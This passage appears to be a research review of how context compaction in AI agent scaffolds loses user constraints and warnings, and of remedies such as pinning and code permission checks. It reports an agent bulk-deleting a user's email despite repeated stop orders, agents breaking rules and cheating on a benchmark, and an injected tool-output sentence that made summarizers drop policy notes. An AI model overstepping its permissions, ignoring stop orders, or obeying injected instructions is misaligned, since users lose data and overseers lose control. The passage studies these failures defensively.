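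Compaction raised violations by about 42 percentage points compared with the full history, almost to the level of sessions in which nobody had stated the rule. The model could follow the rule when it was restored to the shortened text, so the rest of that text did not prevent compliance.

The agent did far better when the rule was restored after compaction than when the history was never compacted. The restored rule came just before the request in a short input, while in the full history it came about 100,000 tokens earlier. V(present), the result when the caution is in the input, therefore depends on where the scaffold puts the caution as well as on the model.

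Results from two smaller models show why the comparison needs all four conditions. In the test with two fixed answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B chose the compliant one in 44.5 percent of cases without the constraint and 45.7 percent with it at the start of the full history. Gemma-4-E4B did so in 37.9 and 39.3 percent. The constraint had almost no effect on either model, even though it was in their input. After compaction by gpt-oss-120b, compliance rose to 59.8 percent for Qwen and 45.8 percent for Gemma, probably because some summaries kept the constraint in a much shorter input. With the constraint restored, both models complied more than 99 percent of the time.

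These two models did no better with the full history than with the compacted one, so anyone comparing only the compacted and restored versions would be wrong to blame compaction for the whole gap between them. Comparing only the full and compacted histories would suggest that compaction makes the models more obedient.

### The inbox accident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described the best-known case of a lost constraint. She had asked OpenClaw to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began trashing mail in bulk. The screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show a command meant to remove everything older than February 15 that was not on the agent's keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to, and then twice ordered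 it to stop. The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

Yue said that the arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to her, and CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, notes that public sources do not independently confirm it.

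The agent's behavior fits her account. It still had a keep list, which it needed for the task, but acted as if it had no order to wait. Summaries in the experiments above lost the same kind of information. But according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. A leftover instruction would make deletion more likely whether or not the order to wait was in the input.

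The agent's own account doesn't establish whether the model ignored a rule or the scaffold had removed it. When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered that it was not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Her question restated the rule, so the model could have given the same answer without any other record of it.

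Compaction probably doesn't explain the missed stop messages either, because it mainly removes old text and these messages were at most a few minutes old. The scaffold may have held them back until the agent finished its current series of tool calls, in which case the model did not read them in time. Or the model may have read them and carried on. The published accounts do not show which happened.

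OpenClaw may have had a way to stop the agent without relying on the model. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded into the software. None of her messages in the screenshots was just that word. If the commenters were right, "stop" alone would have halted the agent, while her longer messages went to the model as ordinary text or waited in a queue.

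### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues ran the email experiment to test whether compaction could lead an agent to delete messages by accident, and the agent did delete messages after its summary lost the order to wait. The agent, gpt-oss-120b, worked through a mailbox of 460 messages, most of them from the Enron email collection. The listing tool returned the full text of messages, so the input grew quickly, and the deletion tool required no approval. When the input passed 100,000 tokens, the same model wrote a summary using OpenClaw's summarization prompt. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Continue", which never authorized a deletion.

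They made 20 such runs up to the first compaction and continued each one five times, with a different phrase each time, giving 100 sessions. In a second condition, they repeated all 100 from the same summaries and mailboxes but added the constraint to the user's first message after the compaction.

| Sessions | Number | Sessions with a deletion | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary lost the constraint | 75 | 28 | 37% |
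| Summary kept the constraint | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| All sessions after compaction | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Constraint restated by the user | 100 | 13 | 13% |

The first two rows give the terms of the formula: 0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.30. If every summary had kept the constraint and the 8 percent rate had held, 22 of the 30 sessions with deletions would have had none. Restating the constraint reduced the number of sessions with deletions by 17. The lost constraint therefore explains between 57 and 73 percent of the violations.

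The lower figure is safer to rely on because it comes from an experiment that changed only the input. The 8 percent comes from 25 sessions, which must have started from only five summaries, since each summary was continued five times. Those five summaries may also have been better in other ways.

The 13 sessions that failed despite the reminder look like failures of the model, but some of the agents may also have had a misleading summary in their input. In one session, the agent wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summary was still in the input in all 13 sessions, and at least one summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

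That change of goal also makes the 37 percent harder to interpret. The user had asked only for suggestions, so an agent with an accurate account of the task would have had no reason to delete anything, even without the order to wait. A summary that dropped the order but kept the goal might have led to fewer deletions. Wang and colleagues did not count how many summaries changed the goal.

The experiment had no condition in which the agent kept its full history, and such an agent might also have started deleting once it had read everything. No session deleted anything before compaction, but at that stage the agent was still working through the inbox and had less reason to delete. The 100 sessions also shared 20 histories up to that point, so the result is effectively 0 out of 20, which is compatible with a true deletion rate as high as 14 percent.

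Nobody continued such a run past 100,000 tokens, and with this setup it could not have gone much further, because the inbox alone was about 157,000 tokens, more than gpt-oss-120b can read at once. A smaller inbox or a model with a larger window would make the comparison possible. The experiment also did not test the agent without a constraint, so it does not show how often the agent deletes mail when asked only for suggestions.

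### Chen's tests of cause

Chen's preprint *Governance Decay* tested more of these conditions, though on much shorter histories. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule when the full history was in its input. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent when they had never received a rule. A larger repetition with five of the models found a rise of 37 percentage points, give or take about 6.

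Chen then edited a summary by hand. GLM-5.1 broke no rules when it had the uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It committed violations in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The last two conditions differed only in whether the rule was present, so its absence caused the violations. Chen ran this part of the test on one model.

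Chen also concludes that the length of the input is not to blame, but the test supports this only for inputs of about 5,900 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues found that models often disregard a constraint that is still in the input. Chen's agents had a short history and one request that plainly conflicted with the rule, which probably explains why V(present) was zero in those runs. In CONPACT's longer tool-use histories, V(present) ranged from about 27 to 61 percent, depending on the model and the form of the test.

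The formula also applies to Chen's data. Three judge models from different companies reread the compacted text of 81 runs and, by majority vote, classified 63 as having lost the rule. Agents broke the rule in 40 percent of those runs and in none of the other 18. The overall violation rate is therefore 0.78 × 0.40 + 0.22 × 0, or 31 percent. One judge marked every text as having lost the rule, so a text counted as keeping it only if the other two agreed that it had.

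### The summarizing model and the acting model

In most of these experiments, the same model writes the summary and then acts on it. Chen separated the two jobs by giving each of three models the summaries written by all three. The table shows violation rates for the five company policies, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts | Average |
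|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |

GLM-5.1 broke no rules in the main experiment, where it read its own summaries. When it read DeepSeek's summaries instead, it broke rules in more than half of its runs, so its good record came largely from the summaries it had written itself. Chen concludes that violations depend on which model writes the summary, not on which model acts.

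The second half of that conclusion goes too far. The averages range from 9 to 60 percent by summarizer, and from 29 percent for Claude to 55 percent for DeepSeek by acting model. The second range is about half as wide but not negligible. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule nearly three times as often as Claude.

The acting model seems to matter most when the summary has dropped the rule. With GLM-5.1's summaries, which presumably kept the rule in most cases, all three acting models behaved well. With the other summaries, the result depended on how each model behaves by default.

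This makes it impossible to assign each violation to one cause. In the inbox experiment, a model that was half as likely to delete mail when the order was missing would have lowered the overall rate from 30 to 16 percent. A summarizer that always kept the order would have lowered it to 8 or 13 percent. Because either change would have prevented many of the same accidents, an investigator cannot add the two reductions together.

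### The place and the kind of rule

Chen's comparison by message type is good evidence that the scaffold matters. The rule, the request and the models were the same each time, but compaction raised violations by 33 to 50 points when the rule was in a user message, memory entry or tool output, and not at all when it was in the system prompt. If the models had become less likely to follow older rules, violations would also have risen for rules in the system prompt.

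The rise in violations after compaction also depends on the kind of rule. The table lists the average rise across seven models for each of Chen's nine rules.

| Rule | Kind | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company policy | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Company policy | 62 |
| Send status reports only through the set channel | Company policy | 43 |
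| Spend no more than $100 | Company policy | 43 |
| Deploy only in the approved region | Company policy | 33 |
| Do not delete a production database | General safety norm | 14 |
| Do not read a secret key file | General safety norm | 10 |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | General safety norm | 0 |
| Do not switch off audit logging | General safety norm | 0 |

The averages differ, at 50 points for the company policies and 6 for the general norms, probably because models learn in training to refuse actions like the last four but don't learn a particular company's spending limit. If an agent deletes a production database after a compaction, the lost rule is therefore probably only part of the explanation. An agent that emails a supplier against a local policy may have had no reason to hold back.

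A user's order to wait for confirmation is closer to the company policies. So is a notice that one firm's reset script wipes the backup, since no model could have learned that in training. But Chen's rules were all instructions, so the results may differ for a warning found in a log.

### Evidence that points to the model

The main evidence that the model, rather than the scaffold, explains a missed caution comes from Salle and colleagues, who state that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction. Their appendix dates the first forbidden action in each run and supports this for only one of three models.

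| Model | Runs that broke a rule | Before the first compaction | Later, rule in the latest summary | Later, rule missing from the latest summary | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

In ten runs of about 1,400 steps each, Claude Opus 4.6 typically broke a rule within about the first 30 steps, while its input still contained the user's message with all three rules word for word. The scaffold had not removed anything by then, so these are clear failures of the model.

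In the two GPT models, by contrast, 15 of the 21 violating runs followed a summary that lacked the rule in question. This timing alone is weak evidence that the missing rule was the cause, because the models' summaries lacked most rules most of the time, and a violation at a random moment would usually have followed such a summary too. Among the 18 later violations with a clear verdict, 83 percent followed a summary without the rule. That is close to the 79 percent of summaries in the team's wider sample that lacked the rule against internet access, the only rule that agents in that sample broke for the first time after a compaction.

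A second analysis looked at each rule after each compaction in 60 runs that had broken no rule before their first compaction. This restriction reduced the risk that cheating had caused a summary to omit a rule. Agents broke a rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the latest summary had dropped it (0.6 percent) and in 3 of the 1,040 where it had kept it (0.3 percent). The rate was twice as high without the rule in the summary, but with so few violations, a gap like this would arise by chance about a third of the time. Many cases also come from the same run, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

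Salle and colleagues did the same for the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat. Among constraints that became relevant again after compaction, the agent broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 it had kept (19%). This difference could also be due to chance.

The table applies the formula to the four sets of results. The last column is the share of violations that would disappear if the caution were always present and the V(present) rate stayed the same.

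| Data | Caution absent | Violations when absent | Violations when present | Violations overall | Share that keeping the caution would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox experiment | 75% | 37% | 8% | 30% | 73% |
| Chen's 81 rejudged runs | 78% | 40% | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| ProgramBench, per rule and compaction | 79% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 45% |
| SWE-chat, constraints that came up again | 15% | 29% | 19% | 20% | 7% |

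The first two experiments used a task that tempted the agent to break one particular rule, so a missing rule quickly led to a violation. In ProgramBench, agents usually had no reason to break the rules between two compactions. The last row comes closest to ordinary use. There the summaries kept most constraints, and in 26 of the 33 violations the agent could still read the constraint it broke.

Lost constraints may still cause more than 7 percent of harmful accidents. Ten of the 26 were feature requirements, where a violation means the agent built something wrong, not that it did something forbidden. For instructions about process, such as pausing for review, the agent broke 4 of the 7 that the summary had dropped and 3 of the 19 that it had kept. A gap this large in that direction would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. For limits on scope, the agent broke none of the 6 dropped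 and 1 of the 19 kept, which is too little data to support any conclusion. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again, so losing them did no observable damage.

Salle and colleagues also recalculated their benchmark scores, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores hardly changed with the number of compactions. The recalculated scores averaged 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction and 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. Runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more chances to break a rule, so this result does not separate the two explanations either.

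Models can neglect cautions that are still in their input, even without compaction. The SEAM agents, for example, confirmed a booking after noting that it was dangerous. Chen cites a study by Gamage in which models followed prohibitions less as conversations grew longer but kept following instructions to do something.

### The summarizer as part of both

The formula treats the scaffold and the model as separate causes, but a model writes the summaries. When code truncates or clears context, it can remove a warning without any decision by a model. A summarizer that drops a rule has omitted something that was in its input, which is also a form of inattention.

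In the ProgramBench results, Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules per summary than GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the scaffold, prompt and task were identical for all three models. Whether a developer blamed the scaffold or the model, they could reduce GPT-5.3-Codex's losses either by changing only the model or by having the scaffold keep the user's first message word for word.

Instructions in other people's text can also influence the summarizer. Chen put a sentence into a tool output telling the summarizer to leave out an outdated compliance notice, and GLM-5.1's violation rate in the main experiment rose from 0 to 22 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted this sentence and broke no rules. A different wording, which claimed that policy notes had to go to save tokens, brought Claude's violation rate to 65 percent on the five company policies. A long document with no such instruction already produced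 40 percent in the same test, so the wording probably added about 25 points, although Chen presents the result as a rise from zero. Obeying instructions hidden in data is a known model weakness, and here the scaffold exposed the model to such instructions while it was writing the agent's only record of the rules.

Asking three questions about an accident is more useful than choosing whether to blame the scaffold or the model. Did a fixed rule in the scaffold remove the caution? If so, that points to a change in the code. If not, did the summarizer read the caution and leave it out? That points to a different summarization setup. If the caution reached the acting model, what else was in the input, and how far back was the caution? Those answers point to a better position for the caution or a better acting model.

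### Records that could settle a case

All three questions depend on text that most agents do not save in a usable form. The transcript on disk is the wrong document to check, because it still contains everything the scaffold has since removed from the model's input. An investigator who finds the user's order there and concludes that the agent ignored it has made the mistake the formula is meant to prevent.

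An investigator needs the exact input of the model call that requested the harmful action, including the system prompt, any summary and any reminders the scaffold added. If the caution is missing, the investigator can go back through earlier inputs to the last one that contained it. The next step removed it. If that step was a summary, the summarizer's input shows whether it received the caution, since clearing may have deleted it long before. OpenAI's encrypted compaction makes the summary unreadable, so the investigator can only test the agent's behavior.

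Even if the caution is in the input, the investigator has to check that it was recognizable. A summary may have narrowed it or attached it to the wrong task, as in the movie list that Min and Chen traced. The investigator can reasonably blame the model's inattention only if the caution was present, accurate and applicable.

For the remaining cases, the investigator can replay the same input many times, then again with the caution removed and again with it moved to the end. A few replays are not enough, because models vary from run to run. If the true violation rate with the caution present is 13 percent, as in the inbox sessions with the reminder, 20 replays will show no violations about 6 percent of the time.

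The summary that OpenClaw wrote and the model's input for each call between 6:00 and 6:03 would settle most of the open questions about the accident with Yue's inbox. Without those records, her explanation of why the model missed the order to wait is plausible but unconfirmed, and there is no basis for saying that the model ignored her messages to stop.

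## Ways to keep cautions in the model's input

Developers can improve the summary, store cautions outside the text that the scaffold shortens, or check the agent's actions in code. Nearly all tests of these remedies use constraints, so there is much less evidence on how to protect warnings.

### Asking the summarizer to keep constraints

The easiest remedy is to improve the summarization prompt. Wang and colleagues added two sentences to Anthropic's one-paragraph prompt, telling the summarizer to preserve every user constraint that should govern later replies and to state each one explicitly, with its conditions. They tested the new prompt on the chat histories, changing nothing else.

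| Summarizer | Retention, original prompt | Retention, added instruction | Compliance, original prompt | Compliance, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.3% | 24.8% | 54.6% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3% | 37.6% | 56.2% | 71.2% |

The instruction uses a few dozen tokens per summary and raised retention more than tenfold, but both models still lost most of the constraints. The compliance figures are inflated because the acting model chose between two answers and picked the compliant one 51 percent of the time even when it had never received the constraint.

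A stronger summarizer can help more than a better prompt, and a cheaper one can lower task performance as well as lose rules. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write the summaries for three larger ones. With Haiku's summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well on PaperBench as with its own, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which may explain why only Opus's score held steady. A developer who changes the summarizer therefore has to test it with the model that will use its summaries.

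### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

A scaffold can also test a summary before relying on it. Usually, the agent stops while the summarizer works and then continues from the summary. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent keep working from its full history while the summary is being written. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints the agent used in the few steps it took during that time, and whether the summary supports the same plan. If the judge scores the summary below 7 out of 10, the scaffold repairs the part the judge identified. Otherwise, the agent switches to the summary and keeps its latest steps word for word.

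In tests of two open-weight models on coding and web research tasks, Slipstream raised success rates in every configuration, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. It also reduced total running time by 11 to 40 percent because the agent no longer waited for summaries. Running the summarizer in the background without the judge achieved most of the time savings but left accuracy about the same, so the gain in accuracy came from the judge's check. The judge rejected 1 to 8.5 percent of summaries. It needed little computation, since it read only the summary and the latest steps, and a much smaller judge model worked nearly as well.

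These experiments measured task success, so they do not show how many prohibitions the check would preserve. The check should catch a constraint that affects the agent's current work. In one of the team's examples, a user wanted an agent to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another, but the summary's instruction was to remove the function everywhere. With the full history, the agent would next have left the second file alone, which contradicts the summary.

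The judge would probably miss a prohibition that matters only later, because it saw an average of 2.1 further steps on the research tasks and 3.7 on the coding tasks. In the invented 90-turn session, the agent would spend those steps editing files. If its reasoning did not mention the order to wait before resetting anything, the judge would have no evidence that the summary needed it. The team found that 88 percent of the errors on coding tasks first appeared within three steps, but a forgotten prohibition causes no error until the agent has a reason to break it.

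### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues propose preserving constraints without relying on the summarizer. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list. The scaffold keeps the list outside the conversation and appends it after every summary.

For each message, the small model also receives the assistant's previous reply, so that it can interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the existing list, so that it does not add duplicates. It adds an instruction only if the instruction would clearly still apply if the user brought up something unrelated several turns later. Each entry contains a one-sentence version of the constraint and a short quotation from the user.

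The table averages the results over six compaction methods. The last column shows compliance when the researchers themselves put the constraint after the summary.

| History | Retention in summary | Retention in list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list | Compliance, constraint restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
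| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

The method probably works because the small model reads one message at a time and answers only one question, instead of searching 100,000 tokens for one sentence. The extra work took 0.03 seconds for a research history, which has a single user message, and at most 13 seconds for a chat history, which has about 257.

The figures cover the 15 planted constraints, all explicit. Limits on actions, such as not sending emails, were the hardest type to extract, with 88 percent retained on average and 83 percent in the chat histories. Real instructions may be even harder. The extraction prompt excludes instructions that apply only to the current task, such as "Don't touch the billing module in this fix." But a coding task can last through many compactions, so the scaffold might need that rule long after the summary has dropped it.

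The small model can also add ordinary messages to the list by mistake. If it did this with 2 percent of them, a chat with 257 user messages would gain about five false rules, and a request to keep one answer short might shorten every later answer. Retention does not measure these errors, because it counts only whether the planted constraint is present. The procedure also never removes entries, so the agent may keep obeying a restriction the user has lifted, unless the newer message is also in the input.

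### Pinning

In Chen's version of pinning, the scaffold copies each rule into a buffer that compaction cannot change. After every compaction, the scaffold adds the rules back word for word and checks that the new input contains them.

With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in 27 runs each. After compaction alone, models broke a rule in 30 percent of runs. A larger test of pinning with five models also found no violations, which puts the true rate below about 1.4 percent for these tasks. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5 percent of a 10,000-token history.

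A defense could reach zero violations by making the agent refuse everything, so Chen also tested seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. Agents with the pinned rule completed 99 percent of them. Agents with the uncompacted history completed 90 percent and refused the rest. Chen suggests that restating the rule made it clearer which actions were allowed and which were forbidden.

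Pinning also worked when the scaffold pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. Labeling outside text as untrusted, a common defense against hidden instructions, did not help. Agents broke the rule in 43 percent of runs with the labels and 40 percent without them, because labeling does not restore a rule that the summary has dropped. Forged claims of authority in the conversation can weaken pinning, and Chen argues that a complete fix would need a channel for the operator's instructions outside the text the model reads.

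A scaffold that pins cautions must first identify them. Chen's sessions each begin with one explicit rule, so they do not test whether a scaffold could find rules scattered through a real conversation. Chen also excludes implicit constraints. These have no single sentence to quote, so pinning could miss a rule that a user spreads over several messages.

Both teams measured compliance right after compaction, when the restored rule was close to the end of the input. A session might run for another 100,000 tokens before the next compaction, and the rule would then be as far back as in the full histories where gpt-oss-120b broke it in about 27 percent of cases. Adding the rule near the end of every call's input would avoid this. Over 100 calls, a 47-token rule would add only 4,700 tokens to a session in which the model may process 25 million.

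### Rules in text that the scaffold reloads

Users can get much of the benefit of pinning without a new tool by putting standing rules in text that the scaffold restores after a summary, such as the system prompt, Claude Code's main project file or OpenCode's instruction files. In Chen's comparison, compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in the system prompt.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found the same pattern in the context managers, the components that decide which text to keep, of AutoGen and OpenHands. Santos-Grueiro inserted a rule into recorded sessions, either in protected text or in ordinary history, and then shrank the available space. The protected rule survived at every size. In ordinary history, AutoGen's token-limited manager kept the rule in only 15 percent of cases when competing material would have filled half the space, and never at three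 quarters or above. OpenHands kept the rule until the material filled the whole space and then lost it every time, whether the manager dropped old text or summarized it.

The recorded sessions had used at most about 11 percent of the available space, so the scaffold would not have removed anything from them. The experiment shows what happens when space runs short, but not how often it runs short.

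This remedy requires the user to know the rule in advance and put it in the right place. If a user types a prohibition at turn 10, it is in the conversation, and few users will stop to copy it into a file. A scaffold can cover these cases by keeping the user's messages word for word, as Codex's plain-text route does up to a limit. This takes few tokens in a coding session with a few user messages, but many in a chat with hundreds. Reloaded rules also usually come at the start of the input, where models can overlook them as the input grows, so the most important ones may need a reminder near the end.

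### What to do when the rules do not fit

Protected text can outgrow the space set aside for it, for example when a company loads a long policy document. Santos-Grueiro's design for this problem, ControlCapsule (which Chen cites as SafeContext), stores trusted rules in a registry outside the conversation. Before each model call, it selects every rule that could apply to any action the agent might take next. The scaffold places those rules in a reserved part of the input and fills the rest with shortened history. If the rules do not fit, the scaffold stops instead of shortening them. It can then split the task, request more space or ask a person.

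Santos-Grueiro compared this with simpler methods in 48 test cases, many of which had too little space for the rules.

| Method | Stopped before calling the model | Called the model with some rules missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the applicable rules, as far as they fit | 0 | 25 |
| Repeat the applicable rules, after checking that all fit | 25 | 0 |
| Repeat every rule, after checking that all fit | 48 | 0 |
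| ControlCapsule, compact format | 27 | 0 |
| ControlCapsule, verbose format | 31 | 0 |

The benefit came from checking that the rules fit. ControlCapsule did no better than repeating the applicable rules with that check, and its extra formatting made the agent stop unnecessarily a few times. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this and presents the design as a pattern to build on, whose other parts, such as recording who issued each rule, still need to be shown to help. If rules are as short as Chen's, 5,000 reserved tokens would hold about 100 of them, so most personal agents would rarely need the check.

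Keeping a rule prevents harm only if the agent would otherwise have broken it. In a separate test with five models and 90 runs, no agent requested a forbidden action, even in the 20 runs designed so that the scaffold would remove or damage the rule. The tool descriptions contained hints of the rules in every run, which may partly explain this. Twenty runs without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14 percent. Chen's agents, without such hints, often broke rules missing from the summary.

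### Keeping more text, or a copy of it

The remedies so far don't help when the scaffold cuts a warning out of a tool output before the model reads it. Cutting whole records, as the repaired kernel-trace scaffold does, at least keeps every field visible in the records that remain. Raising the limits on outputs and history keeps more text, but the model processes the extra text again on each later call. In one comparison, Sehgal and colleagues raised their scaffold's history limit from 80,000 to 150,000 characters, and token use increased from 303,000 to 545,000.

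Saving the full text to a file takes up much less of the model's input, which needs only the path, but the agent then has to open the file. A marker that suggests how to search the file adds only a sentence, but it mostly helps agents find answers they know are missing. It is less help with warnings they have no reason to expect.

When Salle and colleagues saved the whole history to a file before each summary, task scores did not rise. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, although each configuration had only six runs.

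Those scores do not show whether agents used the copy to recover lost rules, but an agent would again have little reason to look for those rules there. A more promising version would save the user's messages in a separate, short file and have the scaffold add a fixed line after each summary telling the agent to read that file before deleting or sending anything. The agent would still have to follow that instruction, so this is less reliable than putting the messages back in the input.

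### Permission checks in code

A permission check runs outside the model. When the model requests a tool call, a program compares the request with a rule and decides whether to run the call. The program enforces the rule even if every summary has omitted it.

In the inbox experiment, some agents deleted mail even after the user restated the order to wait. If the deletion tool had required an approval that only the user could give, none of them could have done so.

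Chen's grading program detected violations in the agents' tool calls after the calls were made. The same checks could have run before each call and blocked any violation, so a scaffold could have enforced all nine of Chen's rules without relying on the model to follow them.

Santos-Grueiro's version writes each rule as a record of who may do what, to which object and under what condition. It covers actions such as deletions, refunds, changes to access rights and exports of personal data, but not free-form instructions. The table divides constraints from earlier sections in the same way.

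| Constraint | What a check would need | Can code enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $100 | The amount in the purchase request | Yes |
| Do not delete until I confirm | An approval the user gives outside the model's text | Yes |
| Do not use the internet | A block on network access | Yes |
| Search the web before answering | A record of earlier tool calls | Mostly, though code cannot tell whether the search was useful |
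| Write an original implementation | A judgment about where the code came from | Only in part |
| Send only the movie titles my friend asked for | An understanding of the friend's request | No |

Checks in code work best for limits on actions, the type of caution the extractor missed most often, so the two methods complement each other. The checks are harder to apply to an agent with a general command line, because a program that blocks one deletion command may let through a script that deletes the same files. Withholding the agent's permission to delete is safer than trying to recognize every dangerous command.

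A person or a model also has to translate an instruction such as "don't reset anything until I confirm" into code before a program can enforce it, and the translation can be wrong. The record that the program checks can be wrong too, and in the task-list experiments this led enforcement to block legitimate steps. A user who is asked to approve every deletion may also start approving without reading.

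The model still benefits from having the rule in its input. Without it, an agent may waste steps trying to get around a block, or report the blocked action as done if the scaffold doesn't tell it about the refusal. The model also needs the rule for decisions it makes before any check runs, such as whether a test result meets the condition for a release.

### Warnings found in logs

None of these remedies covers the notice that a reset also wipes the backup. The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it misses the log. Pinning could preserve the notice once something had selected it, but Chen's method selects explicit rules, and the notice only states a fact. ControlCapsule treats most tool output as untrusted material that the scaffold may shorten. A permission check could require approval for every reset, but the user may approve one without knowing that it also wipes the backup.

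The scaffold could also pick warnings out of tool outputs before it cuts those outputs. A program could keep every line that contains words such as "warning" or "do not", or a small model could read the whole output. The small model would have far more to read than the extractor, because tool outputs make up most of an agent's input. Tool outputs can also contain text from strangers. If the scaffold gave extracted warnings the rank of user instructions, anyone who controlled a web page could write a false warning that stopped the agent from working. The scaffold could limit that risk by presenting each warning as information and naming its source.

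The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose each kept line takes 25 tokens and one kept line in 1,000 matters. The scaffold then keeps 25,000 tokens for each serious warning. If those lines stay in the input for 50 later calls, the model processes 1.25 million extra tokens. At Claude Fable 5's input price, that costs about $12.50 before any savings from caching, which is little compared with the cost of losing a backup.

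Space may be a bigger problem than money. A build that prints 300 warnings would add 7,500 tokens, and 20 such builds would add 150,000, most of a 200,000-token window. The scaffold would then have to compact sooner, so keeping the compiler warnings could mean losing the user's constraints. Keeping only one copy of each repeated warning would save most of these tokens, since builds of the same project tend to print the same lines. The agent might also start to ignore warnings if nearly all of them were trivial. Chen's result with 15 extra rules is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about hundreds of warnings.

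Searching later would avoid most of this overhead. The scaffold would save every tool output in full and search them only when the model requested a risky command, such as a reset. It would look for the command's name and add the matching lines to the model's input before running the command. Twenty lines would add about 500 tokens, and only when the agent was about to do something it could not undo. In the deployment example, the search would return the line about the backup even if truncation had removed it forty steps earlier.

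The search would miss a warning that did not name the command, such as "this operation also removes the backup". It would also need a list of risky commands, which is easier to write for common tools than for one company's scripts. The proposal is based on how the losses occur, and the planted-warning experiment described earlier could test it.
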